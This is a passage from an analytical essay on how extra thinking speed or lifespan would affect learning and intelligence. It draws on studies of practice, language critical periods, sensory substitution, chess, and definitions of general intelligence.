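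Davis's example shows that a habit of mind can limit a person as firmly as a shortage of time, though the limit may not be permanent. The scientist might change his mind after two hundred years of failed predictions, or he might get better at explaining them away. The *Superintelligence 5* guide says that one fast mind can usually match a team by doing each member's job in turn, but that a team also brings different knowledge and approaches. A thousand years of physics by successive generations includes many people who never accepted their teachers' assumptions, an advantage that one person working for as long might lack.

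When the debate resumed the next month, Aaronson no longer relied on speed. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no real mechanism corresponds to. Aaronson answers that by superintelligence he doesn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed", but a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was beyond an average person. This is closer to quality superintelligence. It is also a stronger claim, because a fast Einstein needs only a known kind of mind and faster hardware, while nobody has yet met a mind that far beyond von Neumann's.

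### What follows for the three views

People who call human intelligence specialised can use the experiment to separate evidence that the mind is slow from evidence that it has the wrong structure. Much of human weakness at chess, for example, may be due to slowness. The child with a shuffled optic nerve is better evidence for their view, because LeCun predicts that she would never see normally, however long she had. But imagining her brain at a higher speed doesn't test that prediction, because whether we imagine her learning to see depends on whether we already think the cortex could eventually find the hidden layout.

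The sped-up dog is more helpful to the view that humans are general compared with other animals. The example makes the idea that a human is only a faster dog implausible, and the ages of real dogs and children support this. But it doesn't show how wide a range of things humans can learn. Even if people could learn only one more kind of thing than dogs, a thousand years of dog life would still not produce human insight.

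The thought experiment gives the least support to the claim that humans could learn anything. The derivation shows that a speed-up doesn't change the range of things a mind can eventually learn, but it doesn't establish what that range includes, and the universalist claims that it includes everything. Vinge's dog doesn't settle this, because universalists and believers in cognitive closure both expect a sped-up dog to still have only a dog's abilities. Deutsch can say that dogs are below the threshold for explanation and humans are above it, while someone who believes in cognitive closure can say that humans have a limit too, but a higher one.

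Nobody knows what a person would think of in a thousand years, so when we imagine it, we tend to extrapolate from what we already believe about her. We expect Einstein to keep making discoveries because we remember him for two great ones, and Davis's scientist to keep missing them because the story presents him as someone who missed them. Only observation can show when a real mind stops improving, and in a human life we can observe at most the first few decades of *S*(*t*).

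## What extra thinking time does for learning a skill

Someone learning to bake bread tries a recipe, waits overnight for the dough to rise, tastes the loaf and works out what to change. If her mind ran a thousand times faster, she could do far more thinking about each loaf, but the dough would still take all night to rise. How much the speed-up helped would depend on what share of her learning time she spends thinking.

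### What a learner needs besides thought

Learning a skill depends on at least five things: time to think, new data, feedback, memory, and a brain that can still change. A faster mind and a longer life provide these in different amounts. The table compares a mind that runs *k* times faster for an ordinary lifespan with a person who lives *k* times as long at normal speed.

| Input | Mind running *k* times faster | Life *k* times longer |
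|---|---|---|
| Thinking | *k* times as much, and sooner | *k* times as much, but no sooner |
| New data from the world | No more | *k* times as much |
| Feedback from the world | No more | *k* times as much |
| Memory in the brain | No more | No more |
| Thinking done while the brain is young | *k* times as much, if the brain ages by the calendar | No more, unless youth lasts longer too |

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on expertise and argues that people who practise without feedback may just repeat their mistakes. It reproduces psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experienced people perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters do well, while court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers do badly. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they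 were right. A personnel selector rarely learns how the candidates she rejected would have done, and thinking faster wouldn't help her find out. At *k* = 1,000, even a forecaster would wait what felt like 2.7 years for each day's weather.

Extra thought can still get more out of the data a learner already has. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He only felt that something was wrong, because the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire and water had little effect on the flames. Sotala thinks the lieutenant might have worked out where the fire was if he'd had more time. But he noticed the clues because he knew what ordinary kitchen fires are like, and a novice could think for a subjective month in that kitchen without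 realising it was too quiet.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula named after Gene Amdahl to work out how much faster a whole job becomes when they speed up only part of it. Suppose a fraction *p* of the time it takes to learn a skill is thinking, and the rest is waiting for the world. If the thinking runs *k* times faster, the learner finishes sooner by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

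Say the baker needs 1,000 hours, of which 900 are thinking and 100 are waiting for dough and ovens. At *k* = 1,000, the thinking takes 0.9 hours and the waiting still takes 100, so she finishes in 100.9 hours, only about 10 times faster. Speeding up her thinking further can't make her learn more than 10 times faster while the 100 hours of waiting remain.

| Share of the time that is thinking | Overall gain at *k* = 10 | At *k* = 1,000 | At *k* = 1,000,000 |
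|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures hold only if the learner approaches the task the same way as before, and a fast thinker probably wouldn't. The baker could plan each loaf much more carefully and so learn more from each one. Suppose ten times as much thinking cut her waiting to 20 hours. At *k* = 1,000, her 9,000 hours of thought would take 9 hours on the clock, and she would finish in 29 hours, about 34 times faster than the original 1,000. At normal speed, the same approach would take 9,020 hours. So the formula can understate the benefit of speed when thought can replace some of the data, though presumably not all of it.

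### A year of study in a day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the writer Gwern, considers what a speed-up would be worth in practice. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, is a room that opens once a day. A year passes inside between openings, so the people in it live 365 times faster than everyone else. Gwern looks for ways to make money or do research with it and finds surprisingly few.

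The people inside can't send messages or receive supplies. If a researcher's hard drive fails in the first week, or she needs one fact from a colleague, she may wait a year. With nobody to challenge her, she can easily spend a month on a mistake that an outsider would notice immediately. A group would do better, but its members could all convince one another of the same error. Everybody inside also ages a full year. A student who went in for a few weeks of outside time could earn a dozen doctorates, but she would be middle-aged when she came out.

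Gwern finds a few uses where being early is worth a lot, such as a hedge fund's research or a software company's list of unfixed bugs. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too, because the programmers' new features would still need testing and shipping in the ordinary world.

An emulated mind, or upload, would avoid much of this:

- It could stay connected to the internet. At 365 times normal speed, a page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes, which is annoying but much better than having to wait for a door to open.
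- It could work on something else while it waited, or slow itself down to normal speed.
- It could rely on ordinary power stations and factories, so it wouldn't have to bring a year's supplies.
- Its owners could change it in ways nobody can change a person.
- It need not age, so a dozen doctorates wouldn't use up its best years.

Changing the mind goes beyond speeding it up, but the other advantages don't require a different way of thinking. Working on something else while waiting is especially valuable. In the example, the fast baker thinks for only 0.9 of the 100.9 hours. If the waiting needed none of her attention, she could fit the thinking for about 110 such skills into the same four days. Each skill would still take 100.9 hours, so Amdahl's law would hold for every one of them. Yet she would learn far more in a week than you might first expect from the law. However, she would have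 to remember all 110 skills with a memory no larger than before.

### Does a faster brain reason better?

People who react quickly in simple laboratory tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Some psychologists infer that a faster brain reasons better because it processes information more efficiently, but the correlation could have another cause. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried to settle the question by making people's brains faster. They gave participants nicotine through the skin and compared it with a placebo, without participants or experimenters knowing who was getting which.

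The participants did a memory task in which they see a short list of items and then say whether a new item was on it. They also took intelligence tests. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract of the study, gives results for 47 people, each tested both with nicotine and with the placebo:

| Measure | Size of the effect (ω²) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| Timing of the P3, a brain signal linked to higher-order thinking | 0.12 | 0.010 |
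| Intelligence test scores | 0.05 | 0.078 |

Here ω² is the estimated share of the variation due to the drug, and the *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Nicotine sped up reactions and the P3, but the *p*-value for its effect on test scores was above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the theory that speed causes intelligence. They suggest that some structural feature of the brain might make people both faster and better at reasoning.

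That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The estimated effect on test scores isn't much smaller than the effect on reaction time, and 47 people are too few to rule out a modest change. The speed-up was also tiny compared with the one in the thought experiment. If a drug made thinking 5 per cent faster, a 40-minute test would in effect last 42 minutes, and almost nobody would expect two more minutes to change a score much, whatever their theory of intelligence.

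Other nicotine studies have conflicting results. In *Smoking and raven IQ*, Stough, Mangan and colleagues found that participants scored significantly higher on the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult test of reasoning with patterns, when they smoked than when they didn't. Cigarettes are hard to disguise, so participants' expectations may have affected their scores. A psychologist at the University of Copenhagen measured attention without rewarding quick answers, and according to ScienceNordic her findings suggest that nicotine makes people faster but less accurate. If nicotine changes accuracy as well as speed, its effect is a poor model of a mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged.

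### Untimed tests and practice

Removing the time limit from a test is a more direct way to add thinking time. Someone who gets two hours for a 40-minute test has three times as long to think, with the same brain. But a correlation between people's timed and untimed scores wouldn't show what the extra time did. If everybody solved exactly four more puzzles, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly despite the improvement. To see the effect of extra time, we need to know how many more puzzles each person solves and whether that number stops growing. Suppose someone solves 20 puzzles out of 36 in 40 minutes, 24 in 80 minutes, 25 in 160 and still 25 in 320. She would seem to be near the limit of what she could do without teaching, though she might solve another puzzle next week.

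Practice covers longer periods and includes feedback. Psychologists often describe its effect with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in practice improves performance by the same factor. If the baker takes 60 seconds to shape her tenth loaf, 30 for her hundredth and 15 for her thousandth, she would take 7.5 for her ten-thousandth. A thousand times as much practice would have made her eight times faster.

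An exponential curve can look similar early on but levels off much sooner. If each hundred loaves halves the gap between her time and a floor of 12 seconds, she will have made nearly all the progress she can after a thousand loaves, and another thousand years would add almost nothing. Choosing between the curves is difficult because a group's average can look like a power law when each person follows an exponential curve but some learn faster than others. A curve fitted to a group is therefore weak evidence of what one person would do with far more practice than anyone has had. Both curves also describe improvement at one way of doing a task, while real learners sometimes discover a better way.

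### Learning a language late

So far we have assumed that the learner's brain stays equally able to learn, but real brains change with age. Grammar is one of the best-studied examples. People who start learning a second language as adults often keep making obvious grammatical errors for the rest of their lives.

The level that language learners finally reach doesn't show when their ability to learn declines. Suppose it takes ten years to master a language and the ability to learn collapses at 15. Anyone who starts after the age of 5 will then fall short of mastery, even though their ability stays intact until 15. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, needed an enormous sample to separate the two. They made an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect of English, and people shared it more than 300,000 times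 on Facebook. They analyzed 669,498 participants' answers to 95 questions, using a statistical model to infer the underlying ability to learn from each person's age, starting age and years of experience. They estimated that this ability holds up until 17.4 years and then declines steadily.

Chen and Hartshorne (2021) enlarged the original study's sample to 1,131,401 people and tried a more flexible model and another way of scoring the quiz. Under all four combinations of model and scoring, the rate of learning began to decline between 17.9 and 18.3 years. They report that the rate dropped by about 50 per cent in the original study. But *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022), a reanalysis of the original data, found a sharp break only among people who learned English outside an English-speaking country or moved to one later. For the rest, a gradual decline fitted better. The reanalysis suggests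 that the breaks, at about 18.6 and 19 years, reflect the end of schooling, not a change in the brain.

A speed-up would have very different effects depending on which cause is right. Imagine a ten-year-old whose mind starts to run at *k* = 100:

- If her brain matures by the calendar, she gets 740 subjective years of thinking before the decline begins at 17.4.
- If the decline comes from accumulated experience, such as a well-practised first language getting in the way of a new one, it could begin after only 27 days on the clock.
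- If it comes from leaving school, it depends on how long her schooling lasts and what she does afterwards.

In all three cases, the people around her would still talk at normal speed. A two-second sentence would last more than three minutes for her, so she would have to learn mostly from books.

Someone who learns half as fast could still learn a language by studying for twice as long. But extra years may not be enough if the rate keeps falling. Suppose it halved every ten years after 18. All the learning a person could do after that age would then equal about 14.4 years at the rate she had at 18, even if she lived to 5,000. A mind at *k* = 100 with a brain that aged by the calendar would get 1,440 years' worth. The earlier result that a speed-up leaves a mind's eventual range unchanged assumed that the mind's structure stays fixed. If ageing gradually takes away the ability to learn, speed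 can let a person master things that a longer life never would.

### Could a sped-up Magnus Carlsen match a chess engine?

Chess should be one of the skills that benefit most from faster thinking, because learning it requires little from the outside world. The rules fit on a page, and players can analyse positions in their heads and play against themselves.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, another essay by Gwern, puts Carlsen's peak Elo rating at about 2882 and that of Komodo, probably the best engine in 2016, at 3358. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. With a gap of 476 points, Komodo should score about 94 per cent against Carlsen, counting a draw as half a win. Engines have become stronger since, but Komodo is strong enough for this example.

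Suppose Carlsen has two hours on the clock for 40 moves, or three minutes a move. At *k* = 1,000,000 he would have nearly six subjective years for each move, but this would add little depth to a full search. Each position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (one move by one player) further ahead takes 35 times as much work. Since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, a million-fold speed-up adds slightly less than four half-moves. Skipping lines that can't affect the result, as engines do, would at best double this to nearly eight.

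If Carlsen checked one position a second for all those years, he would get through about 180 million. Deep Blue examined roughly that many every second in 1997. But strong players can reject most moves at a glance, so they search far fewer positions. If Carlsen seriously considered only three moves in each position, the speed-up would let him look twelve or thirteen half-moves further ahead.

The result depends on how many rating points he gains each time his thinking time doubles. He starts 476 points behind and gets 20 doublings, so he needs about 24 points per doubling to draw level. The table shows the result under some other assumptions.

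| Gain from each doubling of thinking time | Carlsen's rating after 20 doublings | Expected score against Komodo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3082 | 17% |
| 24 points | 3362 | 50% |
| 50 points at first, with the gain halving every five doublings | 3244 | 34% |
| 50 points every time | 3882 | 95% |

We can't tell from ordinary chess which row is right. Three-minute and two-hour games differ by only about five doublings, so we would still have to guess about most of the 20. We also can't compare a player's ratings in fast and slow chess, because each rating is relative to players who had the same amount of time. A proper test would give one player more time than his opponent, or use an engine to measure the quality of his moves at different speeds.

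Carlsen would also have trouble remembering his analysis. After four subjective years on one move, he would have forgotten much of what he worked out in the first year, and tournament rules don't allow notes. He might get bored, too. On the other hand, *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that even grandmasters make mistakes constantly, and that a slight advantage on each move adds up to almost certain victory. Extra time should help him avoid many of those mistakes. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so he could draw without finding better moves than the engine, as long as he avoided losing ones.

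So a sped-up Carlsen might match the 2016 engine, but that estimate depends almost entirely on a number no one has measured. He would certainly be much stronger than the ordinary Carlsen. This suggests that he is weaker than machines partly because he thinks more slowly, though it doesn't show how much slowness matters.

### Programs that practised for centuries

Machines have been the opposite case, getting enormous amounts of practice but learning slowly from each hour of it. In his 2019 interview with AI Podcast, LeCun said that the best programs of a common type needed about 80 hours of play to get as good at Atari video games as a person gets in about 15 minutes. That is about 320 times as long. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, needed the equivalent of 200 years of playing against itself to become better than people, and even then it could handle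 only one map and one type of player. DeepMind fitted those years into about two weeks by running many games at once, a speed-up of about 5,000 times.

LeCun contrasted this with driving. Most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without an accident. He thought a program using the same methods would need millions of hours and would drive off a cliff many times before learning not to. He argued that people can predict what will happen if they turn the wheel because they already have a model of the physical world. Babies learn at around eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall.

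The comparison slightly favors people, since an 18-year-old learner driver has already been awake for about 100,000 hours. Chollet's measure of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency, is meant to account for such a head start. But those earlier hours included no Atari games and very little driving, so people must be able to reuse what they learned elsewhere, and a faster mind without that ability would only get through its 80 hours sooner.

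The Atari figure is now out of date. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero passed the usual human benchmark on a typical game after about two hours of play. It learned a model of each game and used the model to try out moves before making them, so it did more computing for each hour of experience. LeCun had predicted in the interview that models would make this kind of learning faster. EfficientZero also shows that a learner can replace some data with thought, as the fast baker did when she planned each loaf more carefully.

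How much this matters depends on the skill. A simulated game can run as fast as the hardware allows, so a program that needs 80 hours of play can get them in minutes, but a car on a real road takes an hour to collect an hour of driving.

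## How far human learning reaches beyond the tasks evolution prepared

Driving is only weak evidence that humans can learn tasks evolution didn't prepare them for, because it relies on abilities that also helped our distant ancestors, such as judging distances and avoiding moving objects. A harder test is to give a brain information in a form no ancestor ever received and measure how well it learns to use it. Researchers have done this to ferrets by surgery, and to people with goggles, vibrating chairs and coded sounds. The results bear on LeCun's prediction that a child with a scrambled optic nerve would never see as well as other people, but they don't test it directly, because the new signals were still orderly.

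### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Signals from a mammal's ear normally reach its auditory cortex through a relay station deep in the brain. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes experiments in which neuroscientists operated on one-day-old ferrets so that fibres from the eye connected to this relay station. When the ferrets grew up, light triggered activity in their auditory cortex.

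Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the researchers tested whether the ferrets saw the light or heard it. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the animal to go left when the normal side received a light and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced the light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets had great difficulty detecting those lights but still detected sounds, so they had been using the auditory cortex to see. With it they could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but they saw less sharply than with the normal visual pathway.

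After the surgery sent visual signals to the auditory cortex, it also came to resemble visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found groups of cells that responded best to edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the cortex, which normally arranges sounds by pitch, had formed an orderly map of the visual scene, with neighbouring points reaching neighbouring cells.

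Makin and Krakauer argue that even this case doesn't show that a brain region can take on any function. Areas for sight and hearing have similar basic circuits, and they think the auditory cortex applied its usual processing to a new input. Nobody knows whether the operation would have worked if the surgeons had sent the signal to the front of the brain, where the circuits are different. If Makin and Krakauer are right, animals can learn from unfamiliar inputs because some of their circuits suit many kinds of input. That would still be a kind of generality, but the circuits would limit it.

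### Goggles, vibrations and echoes

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore a lens over the other that turned the scene upside down and swapped left and right. At first he reached in the wrong direction for everything, but after eight days he could move around fairly easily. Wearers in later experiments learned to ride bicycles. In 1999 the neuroscientist David Linden and colleagues followed four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. Their movements adapted quickly, but the world never looked upright to them.

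Like LeCun's scrambled nerve, the goggles move almost every point in the picture, but they keep neighbouring points together. A picture with a million pixels in a square grid has about two million pairs of pixels that touch along an edge. Turning the picture upside down keeps every one of those pairs together, while a random shuffle keeps only about eight.

Sensory substitution, which delivers information from one sense through another, changes the signal much more. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the points, so a shape in front of the camera produced the same shape on the sitter's skin. Blind people who moved the camera themselves learned to recognise objects such as telephones and cups. The grid was too coarse to show fine detail, but it kept the picture's layout.

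A program called The vOICe turns a picture into about a second of sound. It scans the picture from left to right, playing higher points at a higher pitch and brighter points more loudly. Listeners have to learn to work out the layout from the timing and pitch. In 2012 the neuroscientist Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues gave an eye test to blind people who had trained with the program for many hours. Several did better than the World Health Organization's cut-off for blindness, which is about a twentieth of normal sharpness. They had learned to make out shapes, but this was still far from normal sight.

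Some blind people also click their tongues and use the echoes to find their way, much as bats do. In a 2021 study, the psychologists Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people to do this for ten weeks. The participants learned to judge the size and angle of objects and to navigate simulated mazes, and a few did about as well on some tasks as people with years of experience. This weakens the argument that human minds must be narrow because bats have sonar and people don't, since people can learn to use a much cruder form of sonar within months.

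Echoes differ from the other signals because the ear sorts sounds by pitch rather than by location. The brain has to work out where an echo came from, partly by comparing the sound reaching each ear. But it does this for ordinary sounds too, so echolocation extends an evolved ability.

### Reading

Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain circuit for reading, and until the last two centuries most people couldn't read. Yet skilled adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute.

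In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. Written words activated a patch of the left visual cortex more strongly in people who could read, including those who had learned late. This patch is in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts. Dehaene thinks it originally helped people recognise objects and faces, and that reading uses its existing sensitivity to lines and how they meet.

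According to Makin and Krakauer, blind people can read braille by touch at an average of 7.5 characters per second, with dots 2.3 millimetres apart. That is 75 words a minute if a word and the space after it take six characters. Reading by touch is slower than reading by sight, but none of our ancestors used their fingertips for anything like it.

Reading is strong evidence that brain areas that evolved before writing can support a new skill, but it is weaker evidence that people can learn any code, because scripts, like chess, are human inventions, and one that nobody could learn would not have survived. A QR code can hold the same sentence as a line of print, but its designers made it for cameras to scan, and hardly anyone can read one by eye. Someone with the rules, a pencil and an hour can still decode one. Perhaps years of practice would let a person read QR codes at a glance, but few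 people have had reason to try.

### The scrambled nerve

Nobody seems to have tested LeCun's prediction directly, and doing so with a baby would be indefensible. Several experiments have tested parts of it.

The claim about artificial networks holds up. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) tested networks on pictures of handwritten digits whose pixels had been rearranged in the same way for every picture. A convolutional network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures, but on the rearranged ones it learned more slowly and never did as well. A network with no built-in preference for local patterns did almost equally well on both, and it beat the convolutional network on the rearranged pictures throughout training. The convolutional network still learned something from the rearranged pictures, so its preference for local patterns made learning harder but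 not impossible.

People do badly when they first see such pictures. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, showed 32 people photographs of objects from ten categories. When each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of moving, people still identified every photograph correctly. When every pixel moved, they did no better than guessing, while the best network got 49 per cent right. But the network had trained on 9,469 pictures with the same kind of scrambling, while the people had seen only 11 sample pictures and got no feedback during the test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people could learn to recognise fully scrambled photographs with more training.

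In the closest animal experiment, Beazley, Sheard and colleagues (1997) found that a lizard's optic nerve grows back after being cut, but without its original order (*Optic nerve regenerates but does not restore topographic projections in the lizard*). In fish and amphibians, the nerve grows back and sight returns, while in birds and mammals it doesn't grow back.

Beazley, Rodger and colleagues then tested whether practice would help (*Training on a Visual Task Improves the Outcome of Optic Nerve Regeneration*, 2003). They trained lizards to catch prey that appeared on one side, cut one optic nerve, and let some of them practise with the injured eye while it recovered. A year later, those lizards could catch prey with that eye, and their nerve fibres again formed an orderly map. Lizards that had practised only with the other eye caught nothing with the injured one, and their fibres were disordered.

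The trained lizards' brains may not have unscrambled their own input. Untrained lizards have a crude map six months after the injury and lose it by the end of the year, so training probably preserved and refined an order that was already there. *Online LI-rTMS during a Visual Learning Task* reports a less hopeful result from 26 adult mice with a genetic fault that disorders their visual maps. In 20 of them, fibres from one part of the visual cortex ended in two or more separate places, and doing a visual task didn't make this less common.

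Amblyopia, or "lazy eye", may be a mild natural case of scrambled visual input. One eye sees poorly, though there is usually nothing wrong with the eye itself. Zhu and Baldwin (2026), in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, review evidence that the nerve connections serving that eye are more scattered than usual and that people see a distorted picture through it. If the scatter helps cause the poor vision, decades of experience don't always let a brain correct even a small amount of scrambling. But the scatter could also result from using the eye less.

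A headset could provide a safer test than surgery. Volunteers could practise for an hour a day with a video picture whose pixels a computer always rearranges in the same way. Researchers could start by swapping large blocks of the picture, then use smaller and smaller ones to see how much more practice people need. If people needed twice as long each time the blocks halved in size, full scrambling would merely be very slow to learn. If they stopped improving at a certain block size however long they practised, LeCun would have much better evidence. Even then, he could be right only about adults, because babies' brains change more easily.

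### A video game without familiar cues

Priors can also slow a learner down when a task doesn't match them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on priors. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its structure or its shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

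| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins that kill | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same background, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
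| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but broader assumptions helped more. Players were slowest when they couldn't assume that things which stand out are worth exploring, or that things which look alike behave alike. These assumptions are useful almost everywhere, so the results support the idea that people have strong priors but don't show that those priors are narrow.

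Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players assumed that the goal was to reach a princess and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

With all the visual cues hidden, people took about eleven times as long as in the original game, and their exploration looked almost random. Many gave up, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Several said they could finish only by memorising the route. But people did finish, and they still had some of their usual priors, such as that objects fall. Dubey and colleagues also describe a harder version with reversed gravity and rearranged keys. The researchers found it extremely difficult, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

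A learning program that started without such priors took about four million actions to learn a simpler game, whether the graphics were normal or unfamiliar. People needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. Removing the familiar cues therefore only about doubled the key presses people needed, and they still learned about 600 times faster than the program. Some of that advantage must come from priors the new graphics didn't remove, or from a better way of learning.

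### Practising one skill seldom helps with another

If people had a single all-purpose learning ability that grew stronger with use, practising chess might make a child better at arithmetic. Psychologists call this far transfer, as distinct from near transfer, in which practice at one task helps with a closely related one.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of children who learned chess or music or trained their working memory. The studies found small to moderate benefits for other skills, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed studies. A later analysis combined 14 earlier ones, covering 21,968 people, and added video games and games that involve exercise. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report that the average benefit for skills unlike the trained ones (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to about two points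 on an IQ test. This benefit fell to zero when the analysis was limited to studies that gave the comparison group some other activity and was corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Training did improve skills similar to the trained ones (near transfer).

Studies differ on what counts as far transfer. *Training Willpower* lists 16 analyses of training programmes, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But it counts improvement on other tests of mental control as far transfer, and those tests are closer to the training than arithmetic is to chess. Gobet and Sala's evidence on chess is also limited, because the stricter comparison included only three groups of children.

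The results suggest that a few hours of brain training won't make someone better at everything, but they don't show that people can learn only a narrow range of skills. A child who learns chess and gets no better at Chinese can still learn Chinese by studying it separately. If every skill took 1,000 hours and none helped with any other, someone who studied 2,000 hours a year for fifty years could learn a hundred skills. A mind running a thousand times faster would have time to learn 100,000 in the same fifty years, though it might forget many of them.

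### Four variables at once

More study time may help less when a problem requires someone to consider many things at once. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, there is a two-way interaction if people prefer fresh bread to frozen and the preference is stronger for white bread than for brown. It becomes a three-way interaction if the difference between white and brown also depends on whether the bread is sliced.

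Halford's participants, who were used to interpreting such data, became slower and less accurate when the problems went from three variables to four. With five, they did no better than guessing. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can handle about four related variables at once.

The participants had the graphs in front of them, so they hadn't just forgotten the numbers. But a person can also find a five-way interaction by subtraction. With two options for each variable, there are 32 numbers, one for each combination. You subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number is left. If it isn't zero, there is a five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, which a patient ten-year-old could do on paper.

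The child would get the right answer without seeing how the five variables work together. Experts sometimes avoid this problem by learning to treat several things as one, as a chess player may do with a familiar group of pieces. This works only if the parts of a problem form recurring patterns, and Halford chose problems that are hard to simplify this way. His result is therefore some of the best evidence for a built-in limit on understanding, but it doesn't rule out that training could extend the limit a little.

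### Which limits would more time remove?

Someone may fail at a task because she is slow to learn it, because she needs a tool such as paper or an instrument, or because she couldn't learn it even with unlimited time and any tool that leaves the thinking to her. More thinking time is certain to help only in the first case. The table sorts the difficulties in these studies by these three causes.

| Difficulty | Kind of limit | Would more time remove it? |
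|---|---|---|
| Finishing a game with no familiar visual cues | Slow to learn | Yes, for players who keep trying |
| Learning many unrelated skills | Slow to learn | Yes, until memory runs out |
| Reading, or finding the way by echoes | Slow to learn | Largely, with practice and feedback |
| Making out shapes by sound or touch when blind | Learnable only with tools | Partly, but the device limits the detail |
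| Detecting a five-way interaction | Learnable only with tools, as far as anyone knows | Probably not without paper |
| Grasping a five-way interaction as a whole | Possibly not learnable | Unknown |
| Seeing normally through a scrambled nerve | Possibly not learnable | LeCun predicts not, but nobody has tested it |

Nothing in the table has been shown to be unlearnable, because no finite trial could show that by itself. Ten days with inverting goggles, for example, is too short to show whether the world would ever look upright.

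The effect of more time can also depend on when a person gets it. Makin and Krakauer describe experiments in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months. When they opened it, the kitten could barely use it, and most cells in its visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect. The kitten had lacked visual input from the closed eye, which a faster brain would not have supplied. Later researchers found that letting such kittens use both eyes together reversed much of the damage, so even a limit that looks permanent may depend on the kind of experience an animal gets afterwards.

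## How definitions of AGI treat humans and speed

Whether a slow learner counts as less general depends on the definition. Players who needed 20 minutes to finish the video game without familiar visual cues would have failed a test with a ten-minute limit and passed one with no limit. Definitions of AGI also differ in whether speed counts, so it is useful to ask whether an ordinary adult, such as the nurse, would qualify under each one, and whether she would score higher if her mind ran *k* times faster.

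### A measure without a clock

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence, Υ, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every μ in *E*.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
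- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit one about 1 in a million.

In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each turn, and the player wins if she guesses the number of heads. With fair coins she should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes her guess. The formula has no term for how long she takes to make each guess. At *k* = 1,000 she would make the same guesses, so she would be the same π and get the same score.

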